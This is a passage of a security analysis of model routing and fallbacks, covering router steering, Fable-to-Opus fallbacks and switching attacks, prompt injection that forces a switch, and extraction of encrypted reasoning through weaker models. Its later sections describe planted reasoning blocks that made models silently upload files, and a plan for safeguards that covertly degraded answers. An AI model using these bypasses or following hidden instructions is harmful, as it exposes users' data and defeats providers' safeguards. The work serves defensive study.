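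Short, readable jailbreak prompts were easier to steer than longer or garbled ones. On two of the routers, steering had almost no effect on a jailbreak that uses nested fictional scenes. An attacker who needs an elaborate jailbreak for the less robust model may therefore have more trouble steering the request to it.

### Defending the router

Attackers can adapt to filters that catch gibberish. In one of Shafran and colleagues' tests, a filter for unnatural text caught 97% of the steered questions and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. After the researchers searched for more natural strings, the same filter caught none. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector that caught more than 99% of existing steering attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal messages on average. A polite request for a quick answer would probably be harder to catch, because many honest users ask for the same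 thing.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) argues that routers should rely on information the application controls, such as the account type and the kind of task. In the notation above, the router would use *R*(*z*) instead of *R*(*m*, *z*), so a user's wording could not affect the routing. That could suit a program that always does the same job. A general chat service would lose most of the benefit of routing, because the router could no longer separate easy questions from hard ones.

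The paper also warns that attackers could gradually influence a router if its operator retrains it on users' behaviour. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 router on such behaviour, but an attacker would need enough traffic to stand out among ChatGPT's many users.

### How ChatGPT chooses now

OpenAI has since given users more direct control. On 11 December 2025, it stopped automatically sending harder questions from Free and Go users to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Some automatic routing remained in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* called the service "a single auto-switching system," and company workspaces had an automatic router that administrators could redirect to a smaller reasoning model.

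In August 2026, free ChatGPT users got a button for more thinking and paying users got a slider, as The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reported. By October, according to OpenAI, asking ChatGPT to think harder no longer changed the thinking level on the Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI had removed that statement from its help page by early December, though ChatGPT itself may not have changed again. Users now choose a model and thinking level themselves, although another model may take over when they reach a limit. Business users can also let ChatGPT think longer automatically when they have selected the fast Instant option.

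Most attackers on ChatGPT have little reason to trick a router, since they can select Instant themselves. Steering matters more in services that hide the choice of model, such as a company's own assistant built on a commercial router.

### Routing towards a safer model

A router can also send risky messages to a more robust model. In 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, and in October 2026 ChatGPT could still switch models automatically for safety. Anthropic's fallbacks instead switch to a less capable model.

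An attacker trying to reach a cheaper model has to make a message look easy. To avoid being rerouted by a safety router, they have to make it look harmless instead, which many jailbreaks already try to do. However, if the safety router only ever moves conversations to more robust models, an attacker who fools it gets the same model they would have had without the router.

The more robust model may also be more capable, which complicates switching to it for safety. If the switch came after the fast model had already given a harmful answer, the stronger model would read that answer, just as it would if an attacker had switched models by hand. The outcome would then depend on *c*, the chance that the stronger model continues after reading it.

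A more ambitious safety router would choose the safest model for each request. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compared this approach with always using the model that had been safest on the training requests. The data were 393 harmful requests with answers from 44 models. When the test requests came from unfamiliar categories, the router gained little. With two models to choose from, it got harmful answers to 22.3% of requests on average, compared with 23.0% for the single model. With all 44, the rates were 8.2% and 11.3%. In most of the model groups tested, the router chose that same single model for every request.

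The router did better on familiar kinds of request, where it beat the best single model chosen with hindsight. But attackers can choose unfamiliar requests, and Bhatti and Vaddina's chat tests didn't include anyone trying to fool the router. Always using the safest model has a drawback too, because the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

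Even a router that makes no mistakes can be limited in how much harm it prevents if it has to choose a model too early. Bhatti and Vaddina also studied AI agents that encounter malicious instructions in the output of a tool, such as a web page or an email. A router that chose the best model every time would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points, partly because it had to choose before the instructions arrived. A chat router that chooses only at the start of a conversation would likewise miss a harmful answer that appears later.

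## Sending risky requests to a less capable model

When a safety classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable, the Claude app sends it to an Opus model instead, which is less capable but may also be easier to jailbreak.

### Why a weaker answer may do less harm

The case for fallbacks depends on uplift, or help in causing harm beyond what a person could get from other sources, such as a search engine. Anthropic believes that models as capable as Fable 5 pose a substantial risk of uplift in cyberattacks and biology. A less capable model provides less uplift even if it answers in full. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives this reason for sending blocked biology requests to Opus 5.

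A fallback also makes a mistaken block less costly. Suppose, with invented values, that Fable's answer is worth 1 to an honest user but does 20 units of harm if the user is malicious. If the only alternative is to refuse, blocking a request is worthwhile when the probability *p* that it is malicious satisfies

20 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*),

which means that *p* is above about 4.8%. Now suppose that Opus answers blocked requests instead, and that its answers are worth 0.8 to an honest user and do no harm. A mistaken block then costs only 0.2, so blocking is worthwhile when *p* is above about 1%.

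Anthropic could therefore accept blocking many requests that were probably harmless. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all biology questions. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, even "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus, although the same question soon got a normal answer. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but people who work in biology or security would have noticed them far more often. An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. In November, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early trials, according to Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*.

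The less capable model that receives a risky request may be easier to jailbreak, and Anthropic's own tests suggest that this is true for hacking. In one test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task, and could restart or rewind whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5 with its safeguards resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. An outside partner also found Fable 5's safeguards against hacking requests more robust than those of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's single-message requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreaks.

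Whether Opus is the safer model to answer a harmful request depends on both robustness and capability. Let *r* be the chance that a model complies and *H* the harm its answer does. Opus does less harm on average than Fable if

*r*(Opus) × *H*(Opus) < *r*(Fable) × *H*(Fable).

In Franco's tests, single persuasive messages worked on Opus 4.8 about seven times as often as on Fable 5. At those rates, Opus would be safer only if Fable's harmful answers did more than seven times as much damage. With the automated search, they would only have to do more than 1.7 times as much. Fable's low attack success rates probably reflect its classifiers as well as its training, so the gap between the models themselves may be smaller.

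Once a classifier has blocked a request, though, the service could refuse instead of falling back to another model, and a refusal does no harm. The fallback still adds little risk, because an attacker who wants an answer from Opus 4.8 can usually select it directly. If Opus is too easy to jailbreak, Anthropic needs to strengthen or withdraw it whether or not Fable falls back to it. This argument assumes that Opus receives the same text either way, which isn't always true when the classifier blocks an answer partway through.

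### Where blocked requests go

Fable's classifiers, like those on Opus 5, check everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier chats and content from connected services. By default, a block moves the conversation to Opus. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation instead, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves. Opus has its own safeguards, which may block the request again.

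In the developer interface, fallbacks are off unless the developer sets them up. Developers can let Anthropic choose the substitute or list up to three permitted models, which the interface tries in order. The interface switches models only when a classifier blocks a request, so if Fable itself declines, the request isn't sent to Opus.

The substitute model depends on the subject and on the model the user selected. The table summarises Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 and its page for Opus 5 and 5.5.

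| Subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Building frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

Opus 5 has no fallback for biology because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could create serious risks. Anthropic considers even Opus 5 too capable at hacking, so it sends flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the newest Fable model uses the same substitutes for cybersecurity and biology. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep an older model running after releasing better ones, although a switching attack also needs an old model in the selector.

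Attempts to extract a model's reasoning are part of what Anthropic calls distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about how Fable handles these attempts. The help page lists distillation among the subjects for which requests fall back to another model, but the developer guide lists no recommended substitute for requests to reproduce the model's reasoning, so those requests remain refused. The case for using a less capable model is also weaker here, since a competitor could learn from Opus's reasoning too.

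### Blocks in the middle of an answer

A classifier can stop a reply before Fable writes anything or partway through. If it stops Fable partway, what Opus receives depends on whether the developer uses streaming, in which the interface sends text as the model writes it.

Suppose Fable has written three paragraphs when a classifier stops it. With streaming, the developer has already received those paragraphs. The interface passes them to Opus, without Fable's hidden reasoning, and Opus continues from where Fable stopped. Without streaming, the interface leaves the paragraphs out of the response, and Opus answers the request without seeing them.

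The streaming version resembles a prefill, except that Fable, not the caller, writes the opening. If a jailbreak had already caused Fable to start a harmful answer, Opus would take over partway through. The experiments on prefill suggest that Opus might then be more likely to comply than if it had received only the request. Fable may also have done the hardest part before the block, so the combined answer could be more useful to an attacker than anything Opus would have written by itself.

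How much this matters depends on how much Fable writes before a classifier stops it, and on whether Opus's classifiers catch the rest. Anthropic hasn't published a test of either for this kind of handover. The version without streaming avoids the problem, but an honest user loses what Fable had already written.

Streaming can also make a developer's records inaccurate. The first part of the response lists Fable, the model the developer requested, and Opus's name appears only later, at the handover. A program that saves only the first model name will attribute the whole answer to Fable.

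### Staying on the substitute and switching back

For about an hour after a fallback, the developer interface sends requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered, if they also allow fallbacks. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It is meant to avoid paying for an attempt by Fable that would probably be blocked again.

To recognise the conversation, the interface stores a hash (a short code calculated from the text so far) and the name of the model that answered, but not the messages themselves. The record applies only within the developer's organisation, and Anthropic warns that the interface may try the original model again at any time.

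Sticky routing makes a switching attack slightly less convenient, because an innocent-looking follow-up goes to Opus instead of Fable. But it is meant to save money, and an attacker can easily avoid it. A request goes to Fable if it doesn't allow fallbacks, and probably also if its history has been altered, since the hash would no longer match.

A fallback can therefore create the same transcript as a switching attack. The user sends Fable a risky request, and the service routes it to Opus, which answers it. The user then switches back to Fable and asks for a better version. The main obstacle is that the original request may trigger Fable's classifier again.

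Anthropic advises users to edit the earlier message when they switch back, which often prevents another block. This helps honest users whose wording caused a false alarm. An attacker who edits the request in a chat app usually loses Opus's answer, but one with API access can rewrite the request and keep the answer. The classifier would then have to recognise the danger in Opus's answer, even if the messages around it looked harmless.

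### From invisible safeguards to visible fallbacks

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it treated requests for help with frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them, differently from requests on other subjects. Fable would still answer, but less well and without telling the user that it was doing so. Anthropic was worried about speeding up other developers who might build powerful AI without comparable safeguards.

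Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted the original wording of Anthropic's system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" and would work by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or slightly retraining it. It expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers objected within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models in such an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. A researcher who tested Fable on this kind of work could also have published a poor score without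 knowing that Anthropic had caused it.

Late on 10 June, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation of why it had first used an invisible safeguard. According to Anthropic, people can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. An invisible one can cover fewer requests and cause fewer false alarms, so the company could release the model sooner.

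This argument has some merit. An attacker who sees a fallback knows immediately that a classifier has blocked the request, and can keep rewording it until it gets through. If Fable just gave a worse answer, the attacker might not know whether the safeguard had triggered or the model wasn't good enough. But honest users couldn't tell either, and they were by far the larger group.

Anthropic has since made probing more expensive in some subjects. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, it charges for blocked requests about biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, even when the model writes nothing. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before any output. Anthropic says it charges for such blocks only in subjects where it measures few false alarms.

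The change addressed the secrecy but not Howard's complaint about who gets to use the best model for AI research. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals altogether.

### What the redeployment of Fable 5 showed

Three days after the launch, a second dispute raised the question of what Fable's safeguards were preventing. Amazon researchers had bypassed them and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for vetted organisations.

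The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic tested less capable models on the same material, and many of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

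Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted its product back on sale. The company reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but it cites only its own testing for the claim about less capable models.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. If Anthropic is right that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, the user may still get much the same help unless Opus's own safeguards intervene. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

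Anthropic defends such blocks as part of a safety margin. It sets Fable's classifiers to stop many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still reaches only low-risk material. It considers all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be of this kind. A wide margin is practical because blocked users still get an answer from Opus, but because they do, the margin may do little to limit what they can learn.

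With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The current proposal has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

A switching attack should score low on the first criterion if Fable only rewords Opus's answer, and much higher if Fable corrects serious mistakes in it. The attack could score high on the last criterion either way, because people have described the method publicly and it needs little specialist knowledge.

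### Documents that trigger a switch

The classifiers check everything the model reads, so text that the user didn't write can change which model answers. *A PDF Picked My Model* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a test of this in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Kaplan, who works at the security company Origin, selected Fable and asked for a short summary of a one-page handout on undergraduate biology, but Opus wrote it. Opus also answered when Kaplan put the same material on a web page and asked the model to fetch it.

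Kaplan published these results on 28 July 2026. About ten days later, Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier, so the same handout might not trigger a switch today. But the mechanism hasn't changed, and false alarms still happen. Le Goff mentions an independent evaluation in which Fable 5.2 was asked for a plan to make an application more secure, and the request went to Opus 4.8.

A person who knows what triggers the classifier could deliberately trigger it in someone else's session. For example, an attacker could put a paragraph about virology in a software project's instructions file. When a programmer's AI agent reads the file, the conversation moves to Opus and stays there for the rest of the Claude Code session. The programmer gets weaker help with a hard problem and may miss the notice about the switch. With the routers discussed earlier, users had to steer their own messages, but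 here anyone whose text the model reads can influence which model is used.

Kaplan's more serious concern is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent will read. If an injection fails on Fable but works on Opus 4.8, an attacker could first trigger a fallback to Opus 4.8 and then use the injection against someone who had chosen Fable. Kaplan describes this attack but doesn't demonstrate it.

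Its value would depend on how much more vulnerable Opus is, and the difference may be small. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in their resistance to malicious attacks on agents. Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use, but it got the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection. Still, an attacker needs only one successful injection, and a particular injection could work on only one of the models even if their average results are similar.

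Turning off automatic switching, where the product allows it, would prevent the unwanted change of model. But a planted paragraph would then pause the work, which might suit the attacker just as well. Kaplan points out that some malware authors already include text meant to make AI tools refuse to analyse their code.

Origin sells software that records which model did what, so the company benefits if customers worry about unnoticed switches. Kaplan's practical point still seems right, because an organisation that can't see these switches may be unable to explain why one team's results got worse.

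### How OpenAI handles risky requests

OpenAI's closest equivalent is a safeguard for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that the company treated as having high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. The reasoning is the same as Anthropic's, and OpenAI also expected the safeguard to affect only a small share of traffic.

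However, OpenAI's checks initially applied to whole accounts, while Anthropic's apply to each request. A user whose account was switched to GPT-5.2 had to verify their identity through a programme called Trusted Access to get GPT-5.3-Codex back. This meant an attacker couldn't get an answer from GPT-5.2 and then simply return to the stronger model, but an honest user could lose the stronger model for more than the one suspicious-looking request. OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. It also introduced notices about the switch gradually, starting with a test version of the command-line tool.

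ChatGPT's safety routing for sensitive conversations is less similar, because it aims for a more cautious answer, whatever the model's capability. When OpenAI introduced it, many paying users complained about losing the model they had chosen, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

OpenAI chose instead to interrupt the work of GPT-6 Astra, which it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that users of ChatGPT or Codex might have to review a flagged action before the model continued, and that tasks sent through the API would stop. OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards partly to prevent the model from taking unauthorised actions by itself. Human review suits that purpose better than switching to a less capable model, which could still carry out a harmful action that the first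 model had started. However, false alarms are more disruptive, because they can stop a long task unrelated to cybersecurity.

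## Hidden reasoning passed between models

When Fable falls back to Opus, Opus receives Fable's visible text but not its hidden reasoning. Until the summer of 2026, many other switches between models passed on the hidden reasoning too, so an attacker could get a less robust model to reveal the reasoning of a more capable one.

### Why providers hide reasoning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show users at most a summary of their models' reasoning, mainly to prevent distillation. A competitor that trains a model on the full reasoning can teach it every step of a solution, which works better than training on answers alone. Anthropic, which also has a commercial interest in not being copied, argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing bioweapons.

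Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder to copy but doesn't prevent copying. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) introduced models that reconstruct detailed reasoning from a question, its answer and any available summary. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model scored 76.0% on a mathematics test after training on such reconstructions of GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, compared with 68.4% after training on the answers alone.

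Reasoning can also contain harmful material that the answer leaves out. Panfilov and colleagues explain that developers train models to withhold such material from users but not necessarily to avoid it while reasoning. Penalising harmful material in the reasoning could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model.

### Why developers receive an encrypted copy

A model sometimes needs its earlier reasoning to finish a task. Suppose it needs a weather forecast partway through a reply. The model stops writing while the developer's program fetches the forecast, then continues the same reply in a new request. Without its earlier reasoning, it would have to work out again what the forecast was for.

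The provider could store the reasoning between requests, but that adds cost and complexity, and some customers don't want the provider to keep their data. So it encrypts the reasoning and returns it to the developer as a thinking block, which the developer sends back with the next request. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each block holds the full encrypted reasoning and, if the developer wants it, a readable summary written by a different model.

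The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, which hides the text and also reveals tampering. In outline, the provider computes

(*C*, *T*) = *E*(*K*, *N*, *A*, *r*),

where *r* is the reasoning, *K* is a secret key, *N* is a number that the provider uses only once, and *A* is additional data that stays readable, such as the model's name. The developer receives the encrypted text *C* and a tag *T*, along with *N* and *A*. If anyone changes *C*, *N* or *A*, the tag no longer matches and the provider rejects the block.

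The tag doesn't stop someone from copying an unchanged block into another conversation. The provider could prevent this by including the account and conversation in *A* and checking them whenever a block is sent back. The major providers apparently weren't doing this in mid-2026.

### Green's replay experiments

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) described sending encrypted reasoning blocks back to OpenAI and Anthropic in the wrong places. Altered blocks always produced an error, but unaltered ones worked out of order, in other conversations and even in other accounts. OpenAI's blocks also worked with other models, though Anthropic's did so less reliably. Green concluded that each company was probably using a single key to encrypt all users' reasoning.

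In one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number in one account, and Green sent the resulting block in a new conversation from another account. Nothing else in that conversation mentioned the number, but the model's reply included it, which suggests that the service accepted the block and the model used its contents.

However, most replays had no visible effect. If Green had told the model to keep something secret, it mostly did, even after a replay. The experiments showed that reasoning could move between accounts, but they did not provide a reliable way to read it.

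Green also found a leak that better encryption can't fix. A model received a secret byte and instructions not to reveal it. Green asked it to do a long calculation if a particular bit was 1 and a short one if it was 0. The visible answers were the same, but the amount of reasoning and the waiting time differed. A user of an ordinary chat app could measure the delay without seeing a thinking block.

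OpenAI told Green that it couldn't reproduce the findings. Anthropic saw no security implications in them, but said it might add a warning to its documentation. Green accepted this but still advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other conversations and accounts.

### Reading a stronger model's reasoning through a weaker one

Panfilov and colleagues found a reliable way to read the blocks. They gave a capable model an ordinary task, saved its thinking block, and put the block into a request to a weaker model from the same company. The service decrypted the block for the weaker model, as it would after a normal switch, and they used a simple jailbreak to get that model to write out the reasoning. The more capable model never received a suspicious request, so monitoring that model alone wouldn't have revealed the theft.

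The method worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July 2026. Each of the six Gemini models tested could read the others' reasoning. So could each of the six Claude models, except that only Fable 5 could read Fable 5's reasoning. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models could read one another's reasoning and that of older models, while the older models could read only their own.

The difficulty of the attack depended on the weaker model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, one fixed request was enough for every test, while the more capable GPT-5.6 Luna required repeated attempts and different wordings for different blocks. At Haiku's prices, writing out 10,000 long pieces of reasoning would have cost about $720.

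The researchers had no original text to compare with the recovered reasoning, so they compared lengths. For 120 programming problems per model, they divided the length of the recovered reasoning by the length the provider had billed for. In a web summary of the study, Panfilov and colleagues report a median ratio of 1.00 for all three companies, with 82% to 89% of the texts within 5% of the original length. Loose paraphrases would be unlikely to match the original lengths so consistently. The recovered text was also about five times as long as the summaries developers normally see.

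Blair's claim that a service is only as secure as its weakest model fits this attack better than it fits the switching attack. Let *qᵢ* be the chance that model *i* writes out the reasoning in a block when an attacker asks. If *R* is the set of models that can read the block, an attacker who chooses the easiest one succeeds with probability

max *qᵢ*, taken over all models *i* in *R*.

Suppose, with invented values, that the strongest model reveals its reasoning 1% of the time and the weakest model reveals that reasoning 90% of the time. The attacker then succeeds 90% of the time. In a switching attack, the chance of success is the product *a* × *c*, because the stronger model still has to continue after the weaker one complies. Here the stronger model has already produced the reasoning while answering an ordinary request, so making it refuse more often doesn't help. Removing the weaker model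 from *R* lowers the attacker's chance to 1%.

### What the reasoning contained

Developers often publish records of AI agents' work, and many include thinking blocks that the developers can't read. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such records from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and AI models, and recovered the reasoning from 315,320 blocks. A language model searched this reasoning for private information and found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to access online services.

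Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything sensitive, but 4.9% of the sessions did, because one session can have many blocks. Some of the personal data belonged to people whom researchers had invented for tests, but sessions from real users yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses, among other things.

Of the 704 sensitive items in real users' blocks, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation. The other 64 were only in the encrypted reasoning, perhaps because the model had drawn on its memory of the user or because the user had removed them from the visible text before publishing. Some attempts to clean up a session made the problem worse, because when users asked an agent to remove private details, it often listed them in its hidden reasoning first.

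An attacker could also use the method to get harmful information from a model whose answer looks safe. In one demonstration, Opus 4.8 answered a question about car theft with advice for manufacturers, but its reasoning discussed how thieves steal particular cars. Haiku 4.5 then revealed that reasoning. One fairly mild example doesn't show how often the reasoning behind a safe answer would be useful to an attacker.

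### Planting reasoning in a stronger model

Blocks can also carry instructions from a weaker model to a stronger one. Panfilov and colleagues had the older o4-mini reason about an instruction to copy presentations to an outside server, then added the resulting block to a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol. When they asked Sol for a script to add a closing slide, the script also uploaded the presentation, although nothing in the visible conversation mentioned the server.

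In a second test, they planted a block from Haiku 4.5 near the end of a long research task. When Opus 4.7 continued the task, it followed the block's hidden instruction and uploaded its notes after every change. Both tests are demonstrations without a success rate, but they show that a stronger model can treat a weaker model's reasoning as its own, at least when the instruction seems routine.

An attacker could publish a session with a planted block and wait for someone to continue it. The victim couldn't inspect the block, and neither could software that checks only the visible text.

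### How the providers responded

All three providers acknowledged the researchers' report, and the attacks had stopped working by August 2026. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the providers stopped them largely by checking more strictly where a block came from, for example by including details of the conversation in the block.

Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA* reported that Google and OpenAI did not comment. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was working on short-term measures, and stressed that the researchers had not obtained its encryption keys or taken personal data from its systems. This is consistent with the paper, since the method did not need the key and the personal data came from sessions that users had published. Panfilov said that some reasoning could still be extracted, and that a complete fix would require restructuring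 the interfaces.

Already published blocks are harder to protect. Panfilov and colleagues argue that providers should retire the old keys, although this would stop customers from properly resuming old sessions. They advise developers to remove thinking blocks before sharing a session if the agent has handled anything private. Anyone who has already published such a session should assume that others have seen the secrets in it.

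### Anthropic's three checks

Anthropic has since tied each thinking block to the models allowed to read it, the conversation that produced it and, for some models, the account. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the model and conversation checks came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the account check with Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, and all three with Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

The table shows how the checks apply on Anthropic's own API. It leaves out the restricted Mythos models, which can also read some of these blocks.

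| Model that wrote the block | Other models that can read it | Accounts with the conversation check | Tied to the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | None | All | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Created since 31 August 2026 | No |
| Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 | Created since 31 August 2026 | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 | Created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 | Created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |

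For these models, reasoning can pass only to a more capable model. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic said that only the same model or a newer one could read a reasoning block. By that rule, Haiku 5.5, a small model released five weeks later, could have read Fable 5.1's reasoning, but the current list excludes it. Anthropic says it places restrictions on transfers to less capable models that have weaker safeguards.

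The conversation check compares the system instructions, the available tools and all earlier messages with those the model had when it wrote the block. Anthropic introduced it because users could get Claude to reveal the reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. Each block also records the one before it, so a developer can remove blocks from the start of the history but not from the middle.

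Panfilov and colleagues had proposed something similar. If *rₙ* is the reasoning in block *n*, the next block's additional data would include

*hₙ₊₁* = *H*(user ‖ session ‖ *H*(*rₙ* ‖ *s*₂) ‖ *s*₁),

where *H* is a hash function, ‖ means joining texts together, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are extra values mixed into the hashes. A change to the user, the session or the previous reasoning would produce a different hash, and the provider would reject the block. An attacker could still replay an entire conversation in order to a weaker model that was allowed to read it. The conversation check therefore needs the restriction on models as well.

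The check causes problems for honest developers. A program will invalidate all the earlier blocks if it puts the current time in its system instructions with every request, or if it shortens a long conversation by summarising the oldest messages and keeping the recent ones with their blocks. Anthropic offers alternatives for most of these cases, such as adding new instructions later in the conversation instead of changing the original ones.

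With the account check, a block works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one, such as another account in the same organisation. If any other account sends the block, the service removes it and answers without it. Anthropic says this protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for distillers to continue with a new account after a ban. The check would also stop planted reasoning from a stranger's account, but only if one of the covered models wrote it; Opus 5.5's blocks still work in other accounts.

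None of these checks prevents an attacker from adding a message that asks the model to reveal its own reasoning, because the earlier conversation is unchanged and the model has to be able to read its own blocks. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning only "semi-hidden". The secrecy of Fable 5.2's reasoning now depends mainly on that model's own safeguards, including refusing requests to reveal it, and no longer on Haiku's.

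### The one-way rule for Fable 5.2

When a conversation moves to Fable 5.2, the service keeps whatever reasoning from earlier models Fable can read. When it moves from Fable to any model other than Mythos 5.2, the service drops Fable's reasoning. This applies on Anthropic's own API and one version of its Google Cloud service.

Suppose Opus 5.5 starts debugging a program and the developer then switches to Fable 5.2. Fable receives the visible conversation and Opus's reasoning, so it can take into account the explanations Opus rejected. If the developer later switches back, Opus receives Fable's answers but not its reasoning, so Opus may have to repeat some of the work, which takes time and costs money.

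The request still succeeds, and Anthropic doesn't charge for the blocks it drops. It advises developers to keep sending them because Fable can use them again if the conversation switches back. The same rule applies to a switch after a fallback.

### What still passes to the next model

The checks keep the reasoning secret but do very little to prevent a switching attack. An older model's harmful answer still reaches the next model in the visible transcript, whatever happens to the thinking blocks. The conversation check doesn't stop the attack either, because an attacker who switches models doesn't need to edit the history.

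An attacker with API access can still invent earlier assistant turns. Anthropic requires developers to return thinking blocks only while the model is using tools. In an ordinary conversation, developers can leave out all the earlier blocks, so the check has nothing to compare.

The one-way rule could even help a switching attack slightly. If Opus 5.5's reasoning leads it to answer a forbidden request, Fable 5.2 may receive that reasoning along with the answer. The planted instructions show that a weaker model's reasoning can influence a stronger model, so this might raise *c*, the chance that the stronger model continues. It might also lower *c* if the reasoning includes doubts about the request that Opus left out of its answer. Nobody appears to have published a test of either possibility.

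## What a provider can change in the service

A provider can interfere with a switching attack without retraining any model. It can stop one model from continuing a conversation started with another, check the content passed between models, withdraw the models that are easiest to jailbreak, or suspend the attacker's account. In *The weakest model in the selector*, Blair called the weakness relatively easy to mitigate and knew of only one chat service, Anthropic's, that prevented it. Blair was referring to a rule that Anthropic has since dropped.

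### One model per conversation

If switching models opens a new chat, the older model's answer stays in the old chat and the stronger model starts with an empty transcript. Claude.ai worked this way for a long time. The rule appears on an early Anthropic help page that describes the selector as a feature for Pro subscribers, and it was still in place on 16 March 2026. According to Anthropic's current page, users can change the model at any point. That page also lists Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November, so the rule changed between those two dates.

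Neither version gives a reason, and Anthropic's release notes for the app don't mention the change. The launch of Fable 5 in June probably prompted it, because the model's fallbacks put two models in one conversation even if the user never asked to switch. It is unclear whether Anthropic meant the old rule as a security measure. In November 2025, while the rule still applied to ordinary chats, Anthropic told users of its browser extension that they could choose between three models and "switch anytime".

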